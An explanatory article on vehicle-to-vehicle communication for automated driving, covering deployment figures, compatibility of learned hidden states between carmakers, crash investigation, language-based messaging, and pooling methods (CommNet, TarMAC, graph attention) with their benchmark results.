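If the third car's object list includes no vehicle in the oncoming lanes, the lanes may be empty or the car may be unable to see them. The standard therefore also lets senders describe the regions their sensors cover, and receivers can work out which areas a detected object blocks from view. A hidden state distinguishes empty areas from unseen ones only if training made that distinction useful.

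### What cars on the road send in 2026

Cars with V2V radio are already on sale. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* announced in late 2025 that the company had built more than two million cars for Europe with its Car2X system. These cars exchange warnings, locations and other data within 800 metres, in an open format that works across makers. The messages can alert the driver, and the optional Travel Assist can also use them to slow the car for the end of a queue that is not yet visible. In April 2026, Traffic Technology Today reported a Toyota engineer's figures of 2.5 million equipped vehicles and around 3,000 roadside units in Europe.

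China has more roadside equipment but few equipped cars. According to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), the country has over 11,000 roadside units, but fewer than 30 mass-production models have the radio, and only about 4 percent of vehicles had it in 2025. The firm forecasts about 25 percent by 2030 if the government requires the radio. Volkswagen's system uses a form of Wi-Fi that C-V2X radios cannot receive, so some connected cars cannot even exchange their positions.

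Sharing detected objects is at an earlier stage. Neumann (2024), in *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers*, wrote that the industry did not yet consider the 2023 version of the collective perception standard ready for production, and that a revision was under way. Later that year, ETSI published *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024), for checking that different makers' systems work together. In the United States, SAE's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) describes the kinds of data that vehicles, pedestrians and infrastructure could share, but it is an information report and does not define a message. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, from the industry association 5GAA, describes a demonstration by two suppliers, Valeo and Marben, in which two vehicles on the road shared sensor data to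 warn of a crossing pedestrian.

As of December 2026, no carmaker is publicly known to sell a car that sends hidden states, and the standards above have no field for them. A maker could send them in a private format among its own cars, but cars from different makers would need some way to make their hidden states compatible.

### Cars from different makers

Two networks can drive identically and still have incompatible hidden states. Suppose one maker's network stores two numbers, the first for "vehicle approaching" and the second for "lane clear", and another maker's network stores them in reverse. A hidden state of (0.9, 0.1) then means "vehicle approaching" in the first network but "lane clear" in the second. More generally, if a network computes its output from a hidden state h as Wh, then for any invertible matrix P a second network could store h′ = Ph and compute the same output as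 WP⁻¹h′, though the stored numbers may be completely different. Training rewards only the output, so it does not push two makers' networks toward the same numbers.

Real networks also differ in their sensors, designs and training objectives, as *INTACT* notes. *CoDS* (2025) points out that different encoders, which turn sensor data into features, produce features with different sizes and statistical distributions. According to *HeteroPROMPT* (2026), combining misaligned features can make perception significantly worse.

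The simplest way to make the networks' features match is to retrain the networks. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) objects that retraining takes a lot of computation, adapts poorly to new types of car and compromises privacy. Makers may have to give others access to their networks' weights, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret.

Translators avoid this by leaving the original networks unchanged. A small additional network learns to convert one car's features into a form that another car's network can use. *HeteroPROMPT* states that such methods improve privacy and speed up adaptation, but that they also add complexity and can noticeably slow the system down. Newer versions reduce this overhead by learning prompts, which are small sets of extra inputs that guide the conversion.

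The number of translators is also a problem. If each of ten different networks needs a translator for every other network's features, the total is 10 × 9 = 90. *GT-Space* (2026) instead converts all features to a common form, so ten networks need ten adapters, and each new network adds one more. The common form is based on ground truth, the exact positions and types of objects, which are known during training. The network that combines the features still has to learn to handle mixtures, so with three kinds of perception model, training covers all three possible pairs.

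*INTACT* proposes a design in which the ego car guides the retrieval of selected pieces of evidence, so the other car does not have to convert its whole feature map.

This work suggests that incompatibility is manageable for perception, where both networks describe the same physical scene and ground truth provides a common reference. It helps less with a policy's recurrent hidden state, because a memory or a leaning towards an action has no such ground truth. The household experiment is more encouraging. When Du and colleagues trained a LLaMA-family model on hidden states from a Qwen model, it succeeded in 71.0 percent of familiar tasks, about as often as with hidden states from its own family. However, the receiver had been trained on that particular sender's states. In a separate test within one model family, removing the adapter between sender and receiver cut success from 70.5 to 4.1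 percent.

Any translator also has to keep working as the networks change. The Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today put a vehicle's lifespan at 11 to 16 years and named backward compatibility as a priority. A software update that retrains a policy can change the meaning of every number in its hidden state, and other makers' translators may then need retraining too. The makers could agree on one standard encoder, but they would all have to agree to any improvement. Standard messages have a milder form of this problem. The 2024 edition of SAE's message dictionary had to restore compatibility with the 2020 version.

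### Investigating a crash

Suppose the ego car turns and hits the approaching vehicle, although the third car had sent it a message. If the message was an object list, an investigator can check whether it included the vehicle and gave the right position. If it did, the fault probably lies in how the ego car responded. If the message was a few hundred unlabelled numbers, the investigator can't check either of these things by reading the log.

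Du and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot directly read their models' messages, and that this complicates debugging, monitoring and failure analysis. They plotted the messages and found that those for different tasks form distinguishable groups. This grouping is some evidence that the messages have structure, but an investigator could not use it to determine what a particular message meant.

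Investigators can still test a message's effect without reading it. If the ego car logged its observations, its own hidden state and the incoming message, they can rerun its policy with and without the message, provided they have the exact software version it was using. If the car waits without the message and turns with it, the message changed its decision. To find out why the third car sent those numbers, investigators would also need the logs and network from that car, which a different company may have made.

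Engineers can train a decoder that converts hidden states into lists of objects. If the decoder recovers an approaching vehicle, the message contained that information, but the ego car's policy may have ignored it and responded to something else in the vector. A car could also send a readable object list alongside the hidden state, but that list would not show what the policy responded to either.

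A neural driving policy that never communicates is still difficult to investigate, because its own hidden states are as hard to read as shared ones. Sharing adds to the difficulty because the cause of a crash could then be in another car's network.

### Sentences instead of hidden states

Natural-language messages would not require matching networks, and human drivers could follow them. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages with language models that drive cars in CARLA. An earlier version of the method, LLM+Debrief, appeared in *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (2025).

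Every half second, each model receives a text description of what its car can see, together with the messages from the previous step. It reasons in words, then produces a command such as "slow down" and a message to the others. The model's weights stay fixed. After a failure caused by poor cooperation, the models hold a debriefing in which one proposes a joint strategy and the others respond in turn. Each then writes down its own strategy and lessons, which become part of its instructions for later drives. The models practise for up to 60 episodes per scenario.

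In three of the six scenarios, one vehicle can see a danger that is hidden from another. The vehicle that sees the danger may be a stationary truck with no destination of its own. In the other three, the cars have conflicting plans and need to negotiate. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 30 test episodes per run. "Silent, trained" is the better of two methods in which each model learns from its own mistakes and sends no messages.

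| Scenario | Silent, untrained | Talking, untrained | Silent, trained | CoopReflect | COOPERNAUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a blocked view | 0.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 94.4 | 90.5 |
| Red light | 6.7 | 38.9 | 6.7 | 93.3 | 80.7 |
| Left turn | 6.7 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 92.2 | 80.7 |
| Overtaking by negotiation | 7.2 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 95.6 | not tested |
| Highway merge | 0.0 | 32.8 | 84.4 | 93.3 | not tested |
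| Highway exit | 66.1 | 46.7 | 67.2 | 81.1 | not tested |

Messages mattered most where a danger was hidden. In the left turn, the collision rate was 93.3 percent for untrained silent cars and 6.7 percent with CoopReflect. On the highway, the benefit is less certain. Trained silent cars merged successfully 84.4 percent of the time, and each method's results varied more between training runs than the two methods differed from each other. Untrained cars did worse at the highway exit when they could send messages.

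CoopReflect also had higher success rates than COOPERNAUT, which sends neural features, but this does not show that sentences work better than hidden states, because COOPERNAUT has to interpret lidar data, while a program gives CoopReflect's language models correct descriptions of everything in their vehicles' line of sight. Cui, Tang and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable and include COOPERNAUT only as a reference point.

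The original models were also too slow. They needed about 10 seconds for each half-second step, so the simulation had to wait for them. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful drives. It took 0.14 to 0.45 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor, with messages of up to about 300 bytes. It had no collisions in four of the six scenarios, but was too cautious when overtaking was safe. The tests did not fully account for communication delays.

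Untrained models sometimes chose the wrong command even after receiving messages that made sense to people. With CoopReflect, the models eventually settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go", whose meaning depends on the strategy agreed in the debriefing. If one fleet uses "hold" for "I am holding" and another uses it for "you should hold", their messages are incompatible even though both fleets use English.

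A transcript can also mislead a crash investigator. With one of the comparison methods, in which each model stored corrected versions of its past decisions, the messages did not always match the car's actions. The experiments included no human drivers, so they do not show whether a person could read such messages and react in time.

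## How hidden states are pooled: averaging and attention

The ego car may have nine connected cars in range at one moment and three a few seconds later, but its policy network takes an input of fixed length. The pooling rule has to produce a vector of that length from any number of messages, and the order of the messages should not affect the result. Averaging meets both requirements, and it is the method used in CommNet, the 2016 system that established the sharing of hidden states between learned policies. Most later systems use attention, a weighted sum in which some senders count for more than others, and researchers now run CommNet mainly as a baseline.

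### CommNet, step by step

Sukhbaatar and colleagues give every car a copy of the same network. The cars then go through five stages.

1. Encode: each car j turns its observation oⱼ into a first hidden state, hⱼ⁰ = r(oⱼ), where r is a learned encoder.
2. Average: each car computes the mean of the other cars' hidden states.
3. Update: each car computes a new hidden state from its own previous one and this mean.
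4. Repeat: the cars average and update again for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Act: a final layer turns each car's last hidden state into a probability for every action, and the car draws its action from these probabilities.

Two equations describe the middle stages. If k counts the rounds and J is the number of cars, then

hⱼᵏ⁺¹ = fᵏ(hⱼᵏ, cⱼᵏ)

cⱼᵏ⁺¹ = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ hᵢᵏ⁺¹, summed over all cars i other than j.

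The function f is a small neural network, and c is zero before the first exchange. In the simplest version, f multiplies the car's own state by a matrix H and the average by a matrix C, adds the results and applies a non-linear function σ:

hⱼᵏ⁺¹ = σ(H hⱼᵏ + C cⱼᵏ).

H determines what a car keeps from its own state, and C determines what it takes from the others. Dividing the sum of the other cars' states by J − 1 keeps the result on the same scale in light and heavy traffic. In a variant for limited radio range, each car averages only over the cars within range.

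A second round of sharing lets the cars respond to what they received in the first. After one round, two cars approaching a crossing can each know about the other, so in the second round each can send a hidden state that takes the other into account.

When f is a plain feedforward network, CommNet completes two rounds in each time step before any car acts. In the recurrent versions, the cars exchange hidden states once per time step, and each average influences the hidden state of the next step.

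### How gradients pass through the channel

CommNet's designers do not specify what the cars should send. Training works this out by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the loss L, the quantity that training tries to reduce. These rates of change are called gradients. Because an average is a simple sum, the gradient can pass from the receivers' inputs back to the hidden state of a sender i:

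gradient at hᵢ through its messages = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ ∂L/∂cⱼ, summed over all receivers j.

Suppose the ego car turns left and collides, although the third car had seen the approaching vehicle. Reinforcement learning makes the turn less likely in that situation. The gradient passes back through the ego car's network and the average into the third car's encoder. A single collision can therefore change both how cars respond to a message and how they encode what they have seen, but only during training.

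*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a related method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). Its messages are continuous during training, so that gradients can pass through them, but at execution the agents send binary values instead of hidden states. The paper compares DIAL with RIAL, in which agents learn messages from reward, without a gradient from the receiver. Both were tested on a riddle in which prisoners can communicate only through a light switch. When the agents shared weights, DIAL reached the best possible performance substantially faster than RIAL. DIAL without shared weights did about as well as RIAL, which the paper presents as evidence that the gradient is a richer source of information.

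### The traffic junction task

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a small traffic problem that later studies have often reused. Two roads cross on a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Cars enter at random from four directions, with at most 10 on the grid at once, and each is assigned one of three routes. At every time step, a car moves forward one cell or stays still. It sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, but it can communicate with every other car.

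The team loses 10 points for each collision. To discourage traffic jams, it also loses points for each car at every step: 0.01 times the number of steps since that car arrived. A car that stays on the grid for all 40 steps of a run loses the team about 8 points, slightly less than one collision. A run counts as a failure if it contains any collision, so the failure rate does not measure how long the cars waited.

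The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what information it keeps and discards.

| Controller | Feedforward network | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cars, no messages | 20.6 | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| One large network for all cars | 12.5 | 34.8 | 4.8 |
| Messages made of discrete symbols | 15.8 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
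| CommNet | 2.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

With the LSTM, CommNet reduced failures from 9.4 to 1.6 percent. Sending discrete symbols instead helped much less because gradients could not pass through them during training, so the cars had to learn which symbols to send from reward alone.

The large network is a central controller, so in theory it could do at least as well as CommNet, but training did not find such a policy. The simple recurrent version failed more often than cars that did not communicate. Such a network has separate weights for each car's position in the input, so it must learn the same behavior separately for each position, whereas CommNet's cars share one set of weights that improves with every car's experience.

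CommNet's advantage was smaller on harder tasks. On an easier 7 by 7 grid, where two one-way roads cross, it reduced failures from 15.8 to 0.3 percent. On the hard version, an 18 by 18 grid with four connected junctions, two-way roads and up to 20 cars, failures fell only from 26.9 to 22.5 percent. The standard deviation between training runs there was about 6 percentage points, so the gain may be due to chance. Averaging only over nearby cars gave a failure rate of 21.1 percent.

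In another test on the 14 by 14 grid, CommNet succeeded about 90 percent of the time even though the cars could not see each other. This is possible because each car knows its own position and route and can send them. A conventional message listing position and route would give the receivers the same information. The experiment shows that learned messages can replace direct sight of other cars, but not that hidden states work better than conventional messages.

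A separate game tested coordination without any traffic. Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers simultaneously, and the reward is proportional to the number of different levers they pull. Each agent knows only its own identity number. The correct answers used for supervised training assign the levers in order of the agents' identity numbers. With CommNet, agents trained on these answers pulled 99 percent of the levers, and agents trained by reinforcement learning pulled 94 percent. Independent agents pulled 59 percent, which is a weak baseline because choosing levers at random would give 67 percent on average. The trained agents' hidden states suggest that they were communicating their identity numbers.

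### What the cars learned to send

To find out what the cars were communicating, Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined the product C hᵢ, which is what a sender's hidden state contributes to a receiver's update. Most of these communication vectors were close to zero even when the hidden state was not, so the learned matrix C was suppressing most of what the cars broadcast. The researchers suggest this may be because the cars share a channel, and their messages would be unintelligible if they all broadcast at once.

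Cars whose hidden states contributed almost nothing would still have used the radio, because in the equations every car sends its full hidden state and the suppression happens at the receiver. To save airtime, the sender would have to compute C hᵢ itself and skip the transmission when the result was close to zero.

The remaining vectors formed distinct clusters. In two-car runs, vectors from three of these clusters appeared when one car was at particular places on the grid, and the other car tended to brake where the two might otherwise have collided. Cars coming from the left never yielded. The cars had therefore learned a right-of-way rule and used their messages partly to show when it applied.

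### How averaging weakens a warning

Suppose the ego car receives hidden states from nine cars, and only one of them has seen the approaching vehicle. That car's hidden state has a 1 in the position that encodes this warning and the other eight have a 0, so the average is 1/9, or about 0.11. If only two cars were in range, the same warning would produce an average of 0.5. The strength of the signal depends on how many cars are nearby as well as on the danger. The ego car's network could learn to react strongly to 0.11, but it would then react the same way if all nine cars sent a weak warning of 0.11.

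Averaging causes the same problem in training. The one sender that had useful information receives only one ninth of the gradient at the ego car's input, the same share as each of the eight senders that had none.

Attention first gives each sender a score sᵢ and then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(s), with the sum over all senders.

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If the car with the warning scores 4 and the other eight score 0, its weight is 54.6 / (54.6 + 8), or 0.87. The pooled value is then 0.87 instead of the 0.11 that averaging gives.

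Attention also weakens a warning as traffic grows, though more slowly than averaging does. With 50 senders and the same scores, the pooled value is 0.53, compared with 0.02 for the average. Keeping it at 0.87 would require a score of about 5.8 for the warning. If all the scores are equal, attention gives exactly the average, so a network with attention can still average when that works best. But the network has to learn the scores, and a car that gives the warning a low score will miss it.

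### TarMAC: matching senders to receivers

TarMAC, which Das and colleagues published in 2019, calculates the scores from information supplied by both sides. Each car broadcasts a message in two parts. The signature kᵢ, a vector of 16 numbers, encodes the kind of receiver for which the message is relevant. The value vᵢ, a vector of 32 numbers, holds the content. Each receiver j computes a query qⱼ from its own hidden state, which encodes the kind of message it needs. The score is the dot product of query and signature, divided by the square root of their length d:

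sⱼᵢ = (qⱼ · kᵢ) / √d and cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢ vᵢ.

If every entry in both the query and the signature is 1, the dot product is 16 and the score is 16/4 = 4, as in the example above. A signature might mean "for cars travelling from west to east". The sender does not need to know which cars those are. Every car still receives the message, so the targeting saves no transmissions.

For a second round, each car combines the pooled vector with its hidden state, computes a new signature, value and query from the result, and repeats the exchange. In TarMAC, the messages a car sends at one time step influence the other cars' actions at the next, whereas the feedforward version of CommNet delivers messages within the same step.

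Das and colleagues tested the system on the easy and hard versions of the traffic junction. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard errors over five training runs.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 84.9 ± 4.3 | 74.1 ± 3.9 |
| CommNet | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 78.9 ± 3.4 |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 84.6 ± 3.2 |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |

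On the hard version, TarMAC with one round scores 5.7 points higher than CommNet, which is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two results. A second round adds another 12.5 points, and more rounds brought no further gain. The table has no result for averaging with two rounds, so it cannot separate the effect of attention from that of repeated exchange.

In another test, Das and colleagues isolate the effect of attention by comparing TarMAC with a version that averages messages. Four agents search a large picture for coloured shapes. When all four looked for red, both versions succeeded 89.5 percent of the time. When the agents looked for different colours, attention succeeded 85.8 percent of the time and averaging 82.4 percent, with standard errors of over 2 points. This fits the idea that attention helps when receivers need different information, but the measured advantage is small.

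On the hard junction, the cars did almost as well when the content of each message, its value, was a single number as when it was 64 numbers. Attention was highest for cars that had passed one junction and were about to reach the next, where a collision was likely.

### Graph attention in driving systems

Recent driving systems often use graph attention. It treats the cars as the nodes of a graph and connects those that can communicate. Parada and colleagues use it in IntNet to combine incoming messages. Their score for receiver i and sender j is

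sᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a · [W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ]).

W is a learned matrix, a is a learned vector, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. After a softmax over the neighbours and the car itself, the new hidden state is

hᵢ′ = σ(Σ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ).

The receiver calculates the score from the two hidden states, so the sender does not have to transmit a separate signature.

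This formula has a hidden limitation. The vector a consists of one half that multiplies the receiver's state and another that multiplies the sender's, so the score before LeakyReLU is a sum:

a₁ · W hᵢ + a₂ · W hⱼ.

When a receiver compares two senders, its own part of the attention score is the same for both, so their order depends only on the second part, which is the same for every receiver. If a car north of the junction ranks above a car to the south for one receiver, it does so for all of them. However, a car turning left and a car entering from a side street may need warnings from different senders. Parada and colleagues use four attention heads, which are parallel copies of the calculation with separate weights, so their cars can combine up to four such rankings.

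Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, use a newer form that applies LeakyReLU before the last multiplication:

sᵢⱼ = q · LeakyReLU(W [hᵢ ‖ hⱼ]).

The two parts no longer separate, so different receivers can rank the same senders differently. TarMAC's dot product has the same property.

Each additional layer of graph attention requires another exchange of messages and lets information travel one link further. Shaik and colleagues tested the effect of additional exchanges in simulated battles from the computer game StarCraft II, where units could communicate only over short distances. With six units, the win rate was 77.1 percent with one exchange, 83.7 percent with three and 83.8 percent with six. With ten units, it was 90.6 percent with one exchange, 92.7 percent with five and 93.1 percent with ten. Most of the gain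 came from the first few exchanges, but the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

The size of the pooled vector does not grow with the number of neighbours. In a system for drones, *Graph Attention-based Decentralized Actor-Critic for Dual-Objective Control of Multi-UAV Networks* (2025) uses four attention heads that output 32 numbers each, so the pooled vector always has 128 numbers.

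Vehicles can use graph attention without sharing hidden states. In *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), cars at a simulated intersection receive conventional records of other vehicles' positions, speeds and lanes. Each car builds its own graph from these records and runs graph attention on it to decide whether to stop or go. The cars also exchange these decisions, and a further step resolves conflicts between them. In the main test, the completion rate was 97.53 percent and the collision rate was 0.10 percent. In *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026), each vehicle runs graph attention on measurements it has received to manage its radio, and the vehicles exchange no learned vectors. In both systems, the receiver's own network produces the vectors that attention combines. This avoids incompatible hidden states, but the receiver gets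 only what the conventional records contain.

### Pooling with more cars

Parada and colleagues increased the number of connected cars at a simulated intersection from 2 to 10. They compared IntNet with IC3Net, a successor to CommNet that averages messages but lets each car decide whether to send one. The table gives the percentage of episodes with at least one collision.

| Connected cars | IC3Net (average) | IntNet (graph attention) |
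|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 5.2 |

Part of the increase comes from the larger number of cars. If the cars' risks were independent, which is only roughly true, going from 4 to 10 cars would triple the risk per car with IC3Net, from about 0.55 to 1.7 percent, and nearly double it with IntNet, from about 0.28 to 0.53 percent. Adding cars seems to raise the risk more with averaging. However, IntNet also sends predictions of each car's future actions, so the pooling rule may not be the main reason for the difference.

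MAGIC, an earlier system that uses graph attention and sends no such predictions, is easier to compare with CommNet. In Parada and colleagues' lane merge with three connected cars, all three arrived safely in 66.1 percent of episodes with MAGIC and 26.3 percent with CommNet. MAGIC also learns which cars should communicate, so the two systems differ in more than pooling.

Das and colleagues replaced the average in IC3Net with TarMAC's attention and changed nothing else. They tested the change in a grid game where several predators search for a stationary prey. Attention shortened the search from 8.9 to 8.3 steps with three predators, and from 52.4 to 41.7 with ten. The larger team benefited more, although it also searched a larger grid.

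Averaging can be better when the task is to count. If two of the nine senders in the earlier example have a warning, the average doubles from 0.11 to 0.22, while the attention result only rises from 0.87 to 0.94. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, used a counting task. Each agent receives one of two labels, drawn from a larger set, and has to say how many other agents have the same label. With three agents and 24 possible labels, 99.3 percent of answers were correct with averaging and 84.7 percent with attention. With three possible labels and more agents, the results were:

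| Agents | No communication | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 93.0 | 85.8 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 56.4 | 49.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 38.1 | 36.3 |

Attention also learned more slowly, since it has more weights to train. Results with eight or more agents varied a lot between runs, so the gaps there are uncertain. The researchers were surprised that averaging did so well, but the task suits it, because the average of the incoming labels is the share of agents with each label.

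The agents also learned to send values that lose less information when averaged. If two messages can each be 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2 could come from 1 and 3 or from two 2s, but if they can each be 1, 2 or 4, every pair has a different average. Vanneste and colleagues found a code of this kind in a version with three agents and eight labels, where the agents spaced their message values unevenly so that nearly every pair of labels produced a distinguishable average. Such a code is fragile on a radio link. If the senders send 2 and 4 but the receiver misses the 4, it gets an average of 2, as if both had sent 2.

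Training details can matter as much as the pooling rule. Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, retested five systems on a 7 by 7 traffic junction with up to five cars. They also added a penalty to the training loss that favours messages concentrated in a few numbers. GA-Comm is another attention-based system, which first selects relevant senders and then weights their messages. The success rates in percent, with one round of communication, were:

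| System | Pooling | Original loss | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | Average | 74 | 90 |
| IC3Net | Average | 85 | over 98 |
| TarMAC | Attention | 76 | 96 |
| GA-Comm | Attention | about 94 | about 94 |
| MAGIC | Graph attention | 89.3 | over 99.9 |

With the original loss, TarMAC's success rate was only 2 points higher than CommNet's and lower than that of IC3Net, which averages hidden states. Changing the loss raised TarMAC's success rate by 20 points. Das and colleagues had reported 99.7 percent for CommNet on a junction with the same size, number of cars and arrival rate. Success rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when the task appears to be the same. A second round of communication improved the final results of every system except GA-Comm, which instead learned faster. CommNet and IC3Net gained the most, so repeated exchange can make up for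 some of the weakness of averaging.

The number of connections also becomes a problem in very large groups. If every agent sends a message to every other, 10 agents need 90 connections and 100 agents need 9,900. In *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) number the agents and let each send to only one other agent per step, first to the next in line, then to the one two places ahead, then four, eight and so on. With 100 agents, this takes 100 connections per step, and information from any agent can reach all the others within seven steps. Each agent uses a recurrent network to gather what it receives over time.

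This method outperformed existing communication strategies in tests with up to 100 agents, but none of the tests involved roads. It would need changes for traffic, because the numbering ignores distance and could pair cars that are out of radio range. Seven steps may also be too long to wait for a warning about an approaching vehicle. One advantage of vehicle radio is that a single broadcast reaches every car in range, so the number of transmissions grows only in proportion to the number of cars. Each car still has more messages to process as the number of cars grows.

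### What a grid world can show

In the traffic junction task, a car that brakes stops immediately in its current cell, so a warning one step before a collision is always early enough. A real car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared moves another 14 metres before it stops, so the same warning may come too late. The simulated cars also know their own positions exactly, and every message arrives complete. All the cars run the same network, and none has a human driver.

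These simplifications make it easier to change one part of the system at a time. Experiments can then show whether reward alone is enough for cars to learn useful messages, and whether a pooling rule preserves a warning when nothing else interferes. If a method loses the warning under these conditions, improving the radio will not fix the problem.

CommNet greatly reduced collisions on the 14 by 14 grid but did worse than no communication at Parada and colleagues' more realistic intersection, so success on the grid is weaker evidence. Even the intersection simulator delivers every message within radio range without loss or delay.

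## Seeing traffic beyond a car's own sensors

Messages about traffic help a car only where its own sensors miss something. A car's coverage is the part of the road relevant to its next decisions for which it has current information, from any source. Coverage can be incomplete because something blocks the sensors' view, their range is too short, or the car has no information about traffic far down the road.

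An object is occluded when it is close enough to detect but something blocks the view, as the truck does in the left turn. Occlusion is common in cities. *AutoCast* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 53 percent of the labelled pedestrians and 59 percent of the labelled vehicles in nuScenes, a large collection of recorded driving, are occluded. A car without a radio can often deal with occlusion by creeping forward until it can see past the obstacle.

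In a highway test described below, the cars' factory sensors detected a vehicle ahead at up to about 80 to 100 metres. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour needs 64 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, but 225 metres if it brakes gently, at 2. It therefore needs an emergency stop to avoid a stationary queue that appears at the edge of its sensor range. A car that receives no messages can avoid such stops by driving more slowly, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

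Neither remedy helps with a traffic jam three kilometres ahead. Nearby cars can't detect it either, so the information has to come from vehicles that are already there, through relays or a server. In this case, the car needs the average speed of many vehicles rather than the position of one.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose the ego car is waiting to turn left and a hidden car is coming with probability 0.2. Going is worth 1 if the road is clear and −10 if it is not. Waiting is worth 0 in both cases. Without a message, the expected value of going is

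0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2,

so the best choice is to wait, for a value of 0. If the third car can see the lanes and always reports truthfully, the ego car goes when they are clear and waits when they are not:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The message is therefore worth 0.8. It prevents no crashes here, because a car that chose well would have waited anyway. The whole gain comes from the four in five cases where the ego car would have waited unnecessarily.

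When the risk is lower, messages improve safety. If p is the probability of a hidden car, going without a message is worth 1 − 11p on average, which is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. At p = 0.05, a car without messages does best to go, for an average of 0.45. A true message raises this to 0.95, entirely by avoiding collisions. The message is worth most at p = 1/11, where going and waiting have the same average value without it.

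A message is worth nothing if it would not change the action. This is so if a pedestrian on the crosswalk forces the ego car to wait anyway, or if the ego car can already see the approaching vehicle. It can also happen with a message that contains real information. Suppose the third car's detector misses half of all approaching vehicles and the car reports "clear" whenever it detects nothing. After such a report, the probability of a hidden car is

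0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.11,

down from 0.2 but still above 1/11, so the ego car should keep waiting. If the detector misses a share m of approaching vehicles and gives no false alarms, following its reports is worth 0.8 − 2m, which beats waiting only when m is below 0.4. Improving the detector so that it misses 50 percent of vehicles instead of 80 percent makes no difference to the driving. Reducing the misses from 30 to 10 percent triples the value, from 0.2 to 0.6.

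AutoCast uses a practical version of this reasoning to decide what to send. The cars broadcast their planned paths. For every object a car detects, it works out which other cars cannot see the object and whether the object matters to their paths, then gives priority to the most urgent cases. It sends the object's raw lidar points, up to about 200 for a nearby truck. Qiu and colleagues chose raw points over neural features because a receiver may use the data for several purposes, and features could limit how well it does so.

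In CARLA simulations, crashes and near misses were frequent without sharing. AutoCast eliminated all the crashes and deadlocks that occlusion had caused. It worked with up to 40 vehicles in range and kept safety-critical objects visible for two to four times as long as other sharing schemes did. The receiving cars used a conventional path planner, so missing information was enough to explain the crashes, and supplying it did not require sharing hidden states.

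### How COOPERNAUT shares what lidar detects

COOPERNAUT (2022) replaces the raw points and the conventional planner with learned features and a learned policy. It is old for the field, but its tests were unusually direct because the outcome of each scenario depended on something the ego car could not see. The system works in six steps.

1. Thin out: each car's lidar sweep contains 65,536 points. The car divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and replaces the points in each voxel with their centre, which leaves 2,048.
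2. Encode: three transformer blocks update the feature vector of every point using the points around it. Between blocks, the network twice keeps a well-spread quarter of the points. The result is 128 keypoints, each with three coordinates and a feature vector of 128 numbers.
3. Send: the car broadcasts the keypoints and their features.
4. Transform: the ego car converts the coordinates into its own frame of reference.
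5. Pool: where several keypoints fall into the same voxel, the ego car keeps the largest value in each position of their feature vectors. This is called max-pooling. Another transformer block and a final max-pooling step reduce everything to one vector.
6. Act: a small network takes this vector and the ego car's speed and sets the throttle, brake and steering.

The fourth step is simple geometry. If p is a keypoint's position as measured from the sender, its position as measured from the ego car is

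p′ = Rp + t,

where t is the sender's position relative to the ego car and R is a rotation by the difference in their headings. Suppose the third car is 30 metres ahead of the ego car and 10 metres to its right, facing left. A vehicle 20 metres in front of the third car is then 30 metres ahead of the ego car and 10 metres to its left. The feature vector travels with the keypoint unchanged.

Unlike the rules in the previous section, max-pooling keeps a lone warning at full strength. In the earlier example with one warning among nine senders, the maximum is 1 instead of 0.11, and it stays at 1 however many other cars are sending. But the maximum does not show how many senders agree, and a mistaken 1 passes through just as strongly as a correct one.

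The features describe a single lidar sweep. COOPERNAUT has no recurrent memory, so a warning that arrives with one sweep does not affect the car's decisions at later sweeps. Cui and colleagues leave better use of information over time to future work.

Training starts with behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce an expert's commands in recorded drives. The expert is a path-planning program that also receives the raw lidar data of all neighbouring vehicles. The loss is the sum of the absolute errors in throttle, brake and steering. As in CommNet, the gradient passes back through the pooling into the encoder, so the encoder learns to produce features that are useful for driving.

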